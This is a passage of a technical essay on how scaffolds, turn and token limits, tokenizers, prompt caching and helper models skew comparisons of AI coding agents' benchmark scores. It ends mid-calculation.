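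Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied what such updates change. They installed 1,911 releases of five coding agents, redirected each release to a local server, and entered the same one-sentence prompt. The server captured the first request to the main model from 1,886 of the releases. In one release of Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03 percent of the request. The rest was mostly instructions and tool definitions that the scaffold added, and these changed over time.

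Claude Code alone had 494 releases between February 2025 and August 2026, nearly one a day, so "Claude Code" in a results table could refer to any of several hundred scaffolds. Differences between releases might explain part of the gap between its two SWE-bench Pro scores above.

Epoch AI keeps a public version log for its scaffold. Version 2.0.0, released on 12 February 2026, introduced a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits, and scores rose significantly. Because all three changed together, the increase doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Epoch AI re-ran the key models, and its default chart leaves out results from earlier versions. If it had added new models to the old chart without comment, readers would have mistaken the increase for progress in the models.

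### When the scaffold suits one model better

Fixing the version and the provider gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can still favour one model. HAL's team had assumed a "loose coupling" between models and scaffolds, meaning that one scaffold would work about as well for any model. They began to doubt this in December 2025, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench using Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for that benchmark. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data.

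*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares the two scaffolds on four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. Its successor, Opus 4.5, ranks third in CORE-Agent and first in Claude Code. These rankings use scores from before the team corrected several grading errors. The corrections raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95 percent.

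The HAL team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hold back stronger ones. Neither explanation fully fits all four models, because Sonnet 4 gained 14 points from Claude Code although it is older than Opus 4.1.

A scaffold's fit can also vary between models that have nothing to do with its developer. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores for five models in three open-source scaffolds:

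| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of the five in SWE-agent and last in mini-SWE-agent. Most differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Sonnet's 7.6-point drop is less likely to be due to chance, because nearly the same drop appears on SWE-bench Pro, where Wizwand lists it at 50.5 percent in SWE-agent and 43.0 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.5 loses less than 2 points on either benchmark. Both models come from Anthropic, so a developer's preferred tool format can't fully explain why Sonnet drops more.

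CAIS found a difference between developers. It ran three GPT models in both Terminus-2 and OpenAI's Codex:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

All three GPT models did worse in Terminus-2, and CAIS separately mentions that GPT-5 lost 25 points. In Terminus-2, the two Claude models matched or exceeded the scores Anthropic reported. The small GPT models also look much weaker in Terminus-2 than in Codex. GPT-5.4 leads the nano version by 13 points in Terminus-2 and by less than 3 in Codex.

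Scale's results make it doubtful that GPT models depend on Codex's tools. In mini-SWE-agent, which also offers only a shell, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1 percent, higher than its score in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9 percent. GPT-5.4 therefore leads by 7.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points in the other plain scaffold. This 13.4-point swing is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

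The two evaluations differed in more than the scaffold. CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub, where an agent could look up the official fix, and Morph notes that Scale hasn't published which build of mini-SWE-agent it used. Whatever the cause, two respected evaluators each ran both models under its own fixed setup and reached opposite rankings. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for fixed scaffolds, accept this limit and describe the resulting ranking as valid only for the scaffold used.

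Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving models a choice of tools. Epoch AI's scaffold includes one file-editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's, because these companies' models are the most widely used for code and other developers often adopt their formats. A model trained on neither format can still edit files through the shell. This addresses known differences in tool format, but not differences that nobody has identified, such as whatever lowers Sonnet 4.5's score in mini-SWE-agent.

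### Scores as lower bounds

A common scaffold may also understate what a model can do, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. If a model solves 42 percent of tasks in one scaffold, its best result in any scaffold is, apart from chance variation, at least 42 percent and could be far higher.

Let best(*M*) be the highest score that model *M* reaches in any scaffold, and let *g*(*M*) be the amount by which its score in the common scaffold *H* falls short of it. For two models,

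B(model A, *H*) − B(model B, *H*) = [best(A) − best(B)] − [*g*(A) − *g*(B)]

The common scaffold gives the right difference between the models' best scores if both models fall short of their best by the same amount, which they didn't on CORE-Bench. Considering only the two scaffolds above, the best scores are 78 percent for Opus 4.5 and 51 percent for Opus 4.1, a lead of 27 points. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scores 36 points below its best and Opus 4.1 reaches its best, so Opus 4.5 trails by 9 points.

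If a common scaffold lowered every model's score equally, the ranking would still be correct, but the scores would understate what the models can do. That is acceptable for an evaluator who only wants to rank models, but not for one who has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of dangerous abilities. A model that scores 42 percent in the evaluator's scaffold and 78 percent in a better one would not get those safeguards, even though anyone with the better scaffold could use its full ability.

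Better models might need less help from a scaffold, so this problem might fade with time. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that scaffolds have a huge effect "especially on weaker models". Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the idea with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require searching the web and working with files. Before the test, he predicted that the strongest models' performance would vary least between scaffolds.

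The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold failed. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart, compared with 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points, so sensitivity to the scaffold depended more on the model's family than on its strength. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a web browser where the others had a search tool. Even a 14-point gap is no evidence that strong models have stopped being sensitive to the scaffold.

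Tuning the scaffold for each model raises the lower bounds on what the models can do, but unevenly. Starace notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. This is sound for each result individually, but they don't establish which model is better. If one model can solve at least 51 percent of the tasks and another at least 42 percent, the second may still be better.

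### The product and the model

Programmers use models inside products, and they may learn little about those products from tests that use a plain research scaffold. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made this point about the Bash Only list. Its single system prompt is important for a fair comparison, but the list doesn't measure the quality of the different scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues reply that this is a different question. A better scaffold helps people who use an agent, because they want the whole agent to work well, but people who compare models want to know what the model contributed. Both aims are reasonable, and the problem arises only when readers mistake the agent's score for the model's. The coding-agent leaderboard for Next.js, a web framework, avoids this by listing the scaffold in every row. It runs Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and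 many others in OpenCode.

A developer's own scaffold isn't necessarily the best one for its model. In the Terminal-Bench results that Gorinova and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Claude Code comes last of nine scaffolds, at 58.0 percent. Terminus-2, the benchmark's plain scaffold, reaches 62.9 percent, and ForgeCode, from another company, reaches 79.8 percent. A native score shows how well the developer's product works, and it can be well below what the model can achieve with another scaffold.

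### Reporting both scores, with a description

Common and native scores measure different things, so evaluators can publish both. Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex to its Verified results in February 2026, alongside its own scaffold, and CAIS published Codex scores next to those from Terminus-2. If one model leads on both measures, the choice of scaffold probably doesn't explain its lead. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points on the developers' own figures, so these results don't show that either model is better on that benchmark.

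Readers also need to know what was in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form that would accompany every published score. It has seven parts:

- Execution covers the environment, the isolation of the agent from other systems, and the limits on steps and other resources.
- Tools covers the list of tools, the format of each and how the scaffold reports errors.
- Context covers the size limit, the methods of retrieval and compression, and any lasting memory.
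- Scheduling covers the agent loop and the rules for retries.
- Observability covers the records that the scaffold keeps of a run.
- Verification covers any checks of the model's work before it submits an answer.
- Governance covers permissions and the points at which a person has to approve an action.

A retrieval helper would appear under tools or context, so a reader could see that one model had a search subagent and another didn't. Gorinova and colleagues ask for a shorter list: the model, the scaffold version, the dataset version and an exact environment identifier. They would also require at least one extra run that changes something other than the model.

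The two SWE-bench Pro evaluations that disagree about GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show what such a form would add. Their results pages give these details:

| Detail | CAIS | Scale Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Limits | 100 minutes per task | 250 turns, or 50 for some models |
| Reasoning setting for GPT-5.4 | Extra high | Extra high |
| Reasoning setting for Opus 4.6 | Not given | Thinking |
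| Access to project history and GitHub | Blocked | Not given |
| Build of the scaffold | Not given | Not given |

A completed card would list possible causes of the reversal, but to identify the actual cause, someone would have to rerun the same models and change one item at a time.

A card has other limits. A developer could try ten scaffolds and describe only the one with the highest score, and Zhang and colleagues admit that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Closed products are also hard for outsiders to describe. Paixão and colleagues intercepted Claude Code's opening instructions, but their method misses anything the scaffold adds later in a run. Most importantly, a card doesn't remove confounding, because even full descriptions of two scaffolds can't show how each model would have scored in the other's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recommend running at least two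 models in each of two scaffolds, and they tried this design with three models and three scaffolds.

### Scores published in autumn 2026

Comparisons of the newest models still depend largely on scores from the developers' own scaffolds. Morph's survey of SWE-bench Pro results in November 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at 89.9 percent. The figure comes from llm-stats, which collects scores reported by developers. Scale's leaderboard doesn't list the model. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have no score in either place.

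According to Morph, developers run the benchmark in their own scaffolds, with retrieval, tools and turn limits they have tuned. Morph's table of these scores lists each model's price but not its scaffold, yet Morph calls the scores comparable. That doesn't follow, because each scaffold may raise scores by a different amount. The developer's score for GPT-5.2-Codex is 56.4 percent, about 15 points above Scale's 41.0.

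Claude Opus 5.5 is almost 21 points ahead of Opus 4.8 in the same table, and a lead that large is probably at least partly due to a better model. Further down, nine models from five developers score between 62.1 and 64.8 percent. A change of scaffold can easily produce differences that small, so the order of these nine is weak evidence of which model is better.

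## How context and effort budgets change the comparison

Models that run in the same scaffold can still work under different limits. On SEAL, for instance, some models had 50 turns per task and others 250. Giving every model 250 turns would remove that difference, but one model might read ten times as much per turn as another. An evaluator can equalise any of several limits, and each choice leaves something else unequal:

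| Limit held equal | What can still differ between models |
|---|---|
| Context window | How much code fits in it, the number of turns, total tokens |
| Turns | How much the model reads, thinks and writes in each turn |
| Total tokens | How much text a token covers, what the tokens cost |
| Time | The speed of the model and of its servers |
| Money | The price of a token, and so the number of tokens |

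In the *ContextBench* runs, for example, GPT-5 usually took six search rounds and Devstral 2 usually took 22, so a limit of ten would have stopped Devstral 2 less than halfway through without affecting a typical GPT-5 run.

Effort settings such as "high" don't equalise effort either, because each developer defines its own. Playcode, whose app builder offers many models, asked several of them to draw the same picture in code at their top settings. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 122,000 tokens and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 14,000. This was a single drawing, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

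Agents with similar scores can also differ widely in token use and cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three scaffolds, using two models and 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and found that the cost gap between scaffolds was under 10 percent for some models and three- to fourfold for others. A dollar limit that has no effect on one model-scaffold pair could therefore cut short many runs of another.

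### The same code in different numbers of tokens

Because tokenizers differ, the same token limit allows some models more code than others. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured the number of characters per token for ten tokenizers. For code and most other kinds of text, the most and least efficient tokenizers differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent.

The size of the problem depends on which models the evaluator compares. Gubler (2026) found in *Tokka-Bench* that the tokenizers of three recent open models, Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, are almost equally efficient on code, so the same token limit holds about the same amount of code for each.

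Claude models weren't in that comparison, and their tokenizer has since changed. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6. Playcode measured a 2,251-character Python file at 831 tokens with the older Claude tokenizer and 1,022 with the newer one. The newer count is 1.5 times the count for GPT models. At that rate, a 100,000-token window holds about 330,000 characters of such code for a GPT model and 220,000 for a newer Claude model.

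A dollar limit doesn't correct for tokenizer differences. Opus 4.7 costs the same per token as Opus 4.6, so for the same money it may read only 74 percent as much text. Roberts and colleagues suggest comparing context limits in characters or in the tokens of one reference tokenizer. An evaluator can do this for any limit set by the scaffold that fits within every model's context window.

### Ten steps or seventy-five

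Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) show how much a turn limit can matter in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained further on records of agents resolving issues. The model had to write a missing Django method from its description, a task that is easier to specify than a SWE-bench repair. In SWE-agent, it had a limit of either 10 or 75 steps. Without a scaffold, it received the source file in its prompt and answered once.

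| Model | SWE-agent, 10 steps | SWE-agent, 75 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.59% | not run | 64.07% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.62% | 63.51% | 66.57% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0% | not run | 52.92% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.51% | not run | 5.85% |

SWE-agent-LM-32B gained almost 24 points from the extra steps, so it probably failed at 10 steps mainly because it ran out of them. The limit also affects the comparison with the original Qwen model. At 10 steps, the further-trained model leads by 31 points, but without a scaffold it leads by only 2.5. Its further training may have taught it to work in SWE-agent at all, or only to work there faster. Running the original model at 75 steps would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has done so.

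The two smaller models even swap ranks, in large part because the further-trained 7B model often wrapped its answers in agent-style markup that the test program couldn't read.

### Memory and server speed

The computer that runs the agent's commands also imposes limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allocations of computing resources. These ranged from the benchmark's recommended amount, strictly enforced, to no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than with the strictly enforced amount.

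Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was also solving tasks in ways that a smaller allocation ruled out.

A tight memory limit can favour one model's habits over another's. In a statistics task, some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science libraries, which uses up the available memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

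SWE-bench tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but they didn't measure this. They advise being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

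### What happens when the window fills

The experiments below use three ways to keep a long run within its context window:

- Truncation keeps part of a long text, such as the beginning and end of a test log.
- Masking replaces an old tool result with a short placeholder but keeps the model's own reasoning and commands.
- Summarising replaces older turns with a shorter account that a language model writes.

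Suppose a model working on the Django task opened `backends.py` at turn 3 and is now at turn 30. Truncation might leave the first and last lines of the file in its context. Masking would leave only the command that opened the file, and a summary might mention that `authenticate()` is near line 40.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured the effect of truncation on 169 Verified tasks. Both arms ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the same scaffold with different settings. In the control arm, the model saw the full history, and the run ended when the context window was full. In the treatment arm, once the prompt filled half the window, the scaffold kept the four newest tool results whole and shortened the rest, cutting older results more heavily.

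| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved with full history | Tasks solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the treatment raised the resolve rate by 17 points (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 24). In the largest window, fewer than 1 percent of runs reached the limit, so truncation could help little. Truncation may not account for all of the gain, because the treatment also included warnings when the model repeated a failed command and safeguards against a few common command errors.

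Both arms had the same context window and a limit of 480 seconds per attempt, but in the smallest window the control runs took 3,280 turns and 37.8 million prompt tokens in total, while the treatment runs took 6,517 turns and 80.7 million. The control arm solved more tasks per million tokens (1.14 against 0.89), but a larger token budget couldn't have helped it solve more because its runs ended when the window was full.

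Lewis then tested shortening the history on three more models in the smallest window. Mistral's Devstral rose from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nvidia's Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral was ten tasks with the full history and one with the shortened history. Each model attempted each task only once with each history, so some of this change could be due to chance.

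### Masking or summarising

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarising on all 500 Verified tasks. They used SWE-agent, where tool results made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn. With masking, the scaffold replaced all but the latest ten tool results with placeholders. With summarising, it condensed the oldest 21 turns once 31 had accumulated and left the last ten unchanged.

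Masking only slows the growth of the prompt, because the model's reasoning and commands remain. Summarising can keep the prompt within a fixed size, because each new summary absorbs the previous one. The table gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
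| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In four of the five configurations, both methods cut costs by 41 to 57 percent. Summarising had no consistent advantage in resolve rate, so Lindenbauer and colleagues concluded that the simpler method does just as well.

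The two Gemini rows show that the choice can also change a comparison. Thinking improves Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6 points with the full history and by 0.8 with masking, but with summaries the thinking version is 4.6 points worse. The 12-point swing between full history and summaries is almost three times its standard error, but it is the largest of several in the table, so chance may have exaggerated it. Poor summaries could also explain part of the swing.

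Summarising also made the agent take more turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the model to stop. A tight turn limit would therefore cut off more runs with summaries than with masking.

The same masking rule can have different effects in different scaffolds. When the team moved it to OpenHands, keeping ten results made performance much worse, and the agent matched summarising only after they raised the number to 58. They attribute this to OpenHands keeping failed attempts in the history, while SWE-agent removes retries after syntax errors, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

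### When a shorter prompt costs more

Providers cache the processed beginning of the prompt so that they don't have to process the whole history again on every turn, and they charge less for the text they reuse. The cache works only up to the first change in the prompt. If the scaffold masks a result near the top, the provider has to process everything below it again at full price.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, studied what this does to the cost of a run. They made more than 20,000 runs with seven open models from three families, mostly in mini-SWE-agent and a minimal agent of their own. They varied what the scaffold added to the prompt, such as retrieved code, and what it removed. They calculated the cost of a run as

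cost = *U* + *cC* + *pO*

*U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of full-price input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens. Relative to a full-price input token, a cached input token costs *c* and an output token costs *p*. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $50 for output, so *c* = 0.025 and *p* = 5.

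At these prices, a run with 100,000 full-price input tokens, 2 million cached tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.00 + $0.50 + $1.00 = $2.50. Cached tokens make up 94 percent of the total but only 20 percent of the bill. A model that rereads a long history many times would reach a token limit much sooner than a dollar limit.

The same prices determine whether removing text saves money. Suppose the scaffold removes *B* tokens, *S* tokens come after them in the prompt, and the run has *R* requests left. Each remaining request becomes cheaper by *cB*. In return, the provider processes the *S* tokens once at full price instead of the cached price, which costs an extra (1 − *c*)*S*. Removal saves money if

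*RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*

In the paper's example, *B* = 1,000, *S* = 5,000 and *c* = 0.1. The removal saves 100 units on each later request but has a one-time cost of 4,500, so it saves money overall only if more than 45 requests remain. At Fable 5.1's cache price, the break-even point rises to 195 requests. Because of this one-time cost, Anthropic's *Context editing* advises developers to clear enough text at once to justify losing the cache.

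Masking in the style of Lindenbauer and colleagues does the opposite. It removes one old result on every turn after the tenth, and so breaks the cache each time. Yang, Dong and colleagues compared this rolling version with two others on 201 Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Batched masking waits until twenty results have accumulated and then masks the oldest ten together. Break-even masking waits until the inequality holds and then masks everything except the latest ten. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping the full history, first at *c* = 0.1 and then with no cache discount (*c* = 1):

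| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116%, −19% | +87%, −25% | +76%, −24% |
| Batched masking | +5%, −22% | +12%, −4% | −14%, −33% |
| Break-even masking | +3%, −26% | +2%, −21% | +7%, −21% |
| Summarising | +22%, −14% | +28%, +3% | −19%, −53% |

Rolling masking cuts cost by about a fifth to a quarter when cached text is billed at full price, but raises it by 76 to 116 percent when cached text is billed at a tenth of that price. The large savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues reported therefore can't be expected at every provider's prices. Evaluators who compare agents by cost should publish the three token counts separately so that readers can apply other prices.

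### Agents that respond by working longer

The break-even rule assumes that the agent takes the same steps after the removal as before, but in practice it often takes more. Yang, Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent on 115 tasks, and break-even masking lengthened the average run from 92 to 116 steps. When they applied the masking rules to recordings of the original runs, with every action unchanged, batched and break-even masking would have saved 14 to 22 percent at *c* = 0.1. In the real runs, break-even masking cost 9.6 percent more than keeping the full history.

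In mini-SWE-agent, where the effect was smaller, most of the extra steps were searches and rereading. On the Django task, for example, a model might open `backends.py` a second time because the scaffold had masked the first reading. Truncating long outputs as they arrive doesn't break the cache, but it also lengthened runs from 52 to 60 commands and raised their cost by 4 percent at *c* = 0.1.

Models responded differently to the same method of reducing context. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps per run, so a removal had many later requests in which to recover its cost. Break-even masking made its runs 12.7 percent cheaper at *c* = 0.1 and raised its resolve rate by 7.8 points because fewer runs overflowed the context window. Summarising made Qwen3.8-27B cheaper to run at both prices but lowered its resolve rate by 7.8 points. A scaffold that applies one of these methods to every model will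 therefore help some models more than others.

None of the 33 combinations of method, model and scaffold was cheaper than keeping the full history across the whole range of current API prices. All seven models were open, with thinking turned off where possible, so frontier models may respond differently.

Evaluators can also mismeasure cost by running experiments side by side. If two conditions begin with the same prompt on the same server, one can reuse text that the server has already processed for the other. After Yang, Dong and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate of the added cost of supplying retrieved code in one experiment rose from 8 to 36 percent.

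### Choosing a limit, or plotting several

A company choosing an agent can compare agents under a dollar or time limit close to what it would spend in practice. The result may no longer hold after a price change.

Evaluators who want to know what models can do should set limits that few runs reach, as Epoch AI does with its token budget, and report how many runs reached them. If a third of one model's runs end at the limit and almost none of another's do, the comparison partly measures how efficiently each model works.

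Anthropic proposes a way to find such a limit for computing resources. The evaluator guarantees each task a minimum amount, sets a higher ceiling, and checks that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount passed this check. The same check would work for turns or tokens if scores eventually level off.

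If scores keep rising with the budget, any single limit is arbitrary. Suppose model A solves 40 percent of tasks with a budget of $1 per task and 45 percent with $4, while model B solves 30 percent with $1 and 55 percent with $4. A leads by 10 points at $1, and B leads by 10 points at $4. A curve of score against budget shows both results and roughly where B overtakes A.

Lewis's results for three windows form a small curve of this kind. Shortening gains 29 tasks in the smallest window and 11 in the middle one, but loses one in the largest. Testing only the smallest or only the largest window would hide how much the benefit of shortening depends on window size.

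Anthropic published a curve of coding score against token use for Opus 4.7, with one point for each effort level. A curve that compares models with different tokenizers should show money or characters on the horizontal axis instead of tokens. Each point also needs several runs, because Liu and Han found that rerunning the same scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as switching to a different one.

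Evaluators can use one set of long runs to measure how the score changes with the turn limit. They save the code after every turn and run the hidden tests on each saved version, which gives the score at every smaller limit. This works only if the model doesn't know its limit. Opus 4.7 can accept a token budget and use it to prioritise its work, so evaluators need separate runs for each budget of that kind.

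## What happens when a helper model does part of the work

A helper model that runs the searches or writes the summaries can take over a large share of an agent's work. *FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs of GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, in which the model did all its own searching. Reading and searching took up 56 percent of the turns in which it used a tool and 46.5 percent of its tokens. In the median run, the model made more than 15 reads or searches before its first edit.

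### What a helper receives and returns

FastContext, a search subagent developed at Microsoft, takes over this work. The main model sends it the issue or a request in ordinary language. The subagent has three read-only tools, which list paths, search text and read files, and it can use several at once. It returns file paths and line ranges, sometimes with short notes. In the Django task, its whole answer might be lines 38 to 50 of `backends.py`.

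A summariser works on the conversation instead of the repository. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Meta and Harvard that calls a summariser when the conversation nears a length limit. The summariser receives the history and returns a structured summary of the goals, decisions, errors and remaining work.

These helpers make judgments that the model under test would otherwise make:

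| Judgment | Example from the Django task | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The fault is in `backends.py`, not in the login form | The model edits the wrong file or has to search again |
| Diagnosis | The function doesn't check for a missing username | The model repairs something that wasn't the cause |
| What to forget | The summary leaves out the case of a missing password | The patch covers only half of the problem |

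A helper that returns only line numbers leaves the diagnosis to the main model. If it adds the note "should return early when username is None", it has done the diagnosis and most of the repair. A summariser can go further and influence what the main model does next. In the two examples that Wong and colleagues print, the summary ends with a plan and the next step.

The main model can check a line number by opening the file, but it can't compare a summary with messages that are no longer in its context. The Confucius scaffold reduces this problem by letting the agent keep notes in files, which it can search after the scaffold has removed the original messages.

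### One helper for every model, or one for each

Suppose that two models run in the same scaffold, apart from the helper. Write B(M, K) for the score of model M with helper K. An evaluator can then compare the models in three ways:

| Arrangement | Difference in scores | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| Same helper for both | B(model A, K) − B(model B, K) | How well each model directs K and uses its results |
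| Each model is its own helper | B(model A, A) − B(model B, B) | The same, plus how well each model searches or summarises |
| Each product supplies a helper | B(model A, K₁) − B(model B, K₂) | The same as in the first row, plus the difference between the two helpers |

When all models share the same helper, differences between helpers can't be mistaken for differences between models, though each model still sends its own requests, as with any shared tool. Using each model as its own helper makes sense for someone who plans to run one model throughout, but the score then combines how well the model searches with how well it repairs code. Products usually differ in the rest of their scaffold as well as in their helper.

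Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the first two arrangements with three main models in mini-SWE-agent. The shared helper was a model with 4 billion parameters that they had trained for code search. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each cell gives the resolve rate on Multilingual first and on Pro second:

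| Main model | No helper | Itself as helper | Shared small helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7%, 46.0% | 73.3%, 51.5% | 74.7%, 48.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3%, 17.5% | 73.3%, 18.0% | 73.7%, 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.3%, 31.0% | 76.3%, 32.0% | 78.3%, 33.5% |

On Pro, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 33.5 points when each model is its own helper and by 26 when they share the small one. GPT-5.4 may be better at searching, in which case sharing a helper removes part of its advantage. But the drop in its lead could also be chance, since the standard error of the change is about 6 points if the runs are treated as independent. On Multilingual, GLM-5.1 is two tasks ahead without a helper and GPT-5.4 is three tasks ahead with the small one, but these gaps are far too small to rank the two models.

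The small helper matched or beat the main model's own searching in five of the six comparisons, so a shared helper can be useful without being a frontier model. This helper did have some outside influence, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues first trained it on searches by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Helpers also complicate the budgets discussed in the previous section. GPT-5.4 used 17 percent fewer tokens on Multilingual when it served as its own helper, but this figure covers only the main conversation. It excludes the subagent's tokens, which came from the same model at the same price. If an evaluator limits only the main conversation, a scaffold can move most of its searching outside the limit.

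A product's helper model can change between versions. Claude Code's search subagent, Explore, used to run on Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, regardless of the main model. Anthropic changed this in version 2.1.198, and Explore now normally runs on the same model as the main conversation. Two models compared in an older version therefore had the same search helper, while in a newer version each model usually does its own searching.

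Anthropic's current documentation lists an exception for Fable, the company's most expensive line of models. When Fable is the main model, Explore runs on Opus if the user connects through a Claude subscription or an Anthropic Console account, but stays on Fable if the user connects through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. An evaluator comparing Fable with the current Opus would therefore give both models the same search helper on a subscription and different ones on Bedrock. Users can also replace Explore with a version that runs on Haiku. Readers of a score labelled "Fable in Claude Code" can't tell which model did the searching unless the evaluator also reports the version, the type of account and any such setting.

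### A summary that loses a detail

The same helper can affect models differently. Suppose a shared summariser keeps the detail needed for a repair with probability 0.6. Models A and B are equally good at programming, and each fixes the bug with probability 0.8 once it has the detail. When the summary leaves the detail out, A usually relies on the summary and recovers the detail with probability 0.1, while B tends to reopen the file and recovers it with probability 0.7.

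If *k* is the probability that the summary keeps the detail, *r* the probability that the model recovers a lost one and *f* the probability that it then fixes the bug, its expected score is

score = *f* × (*k* + (1 − *k*) × *r*)

For the two models, this gives

A: 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.51

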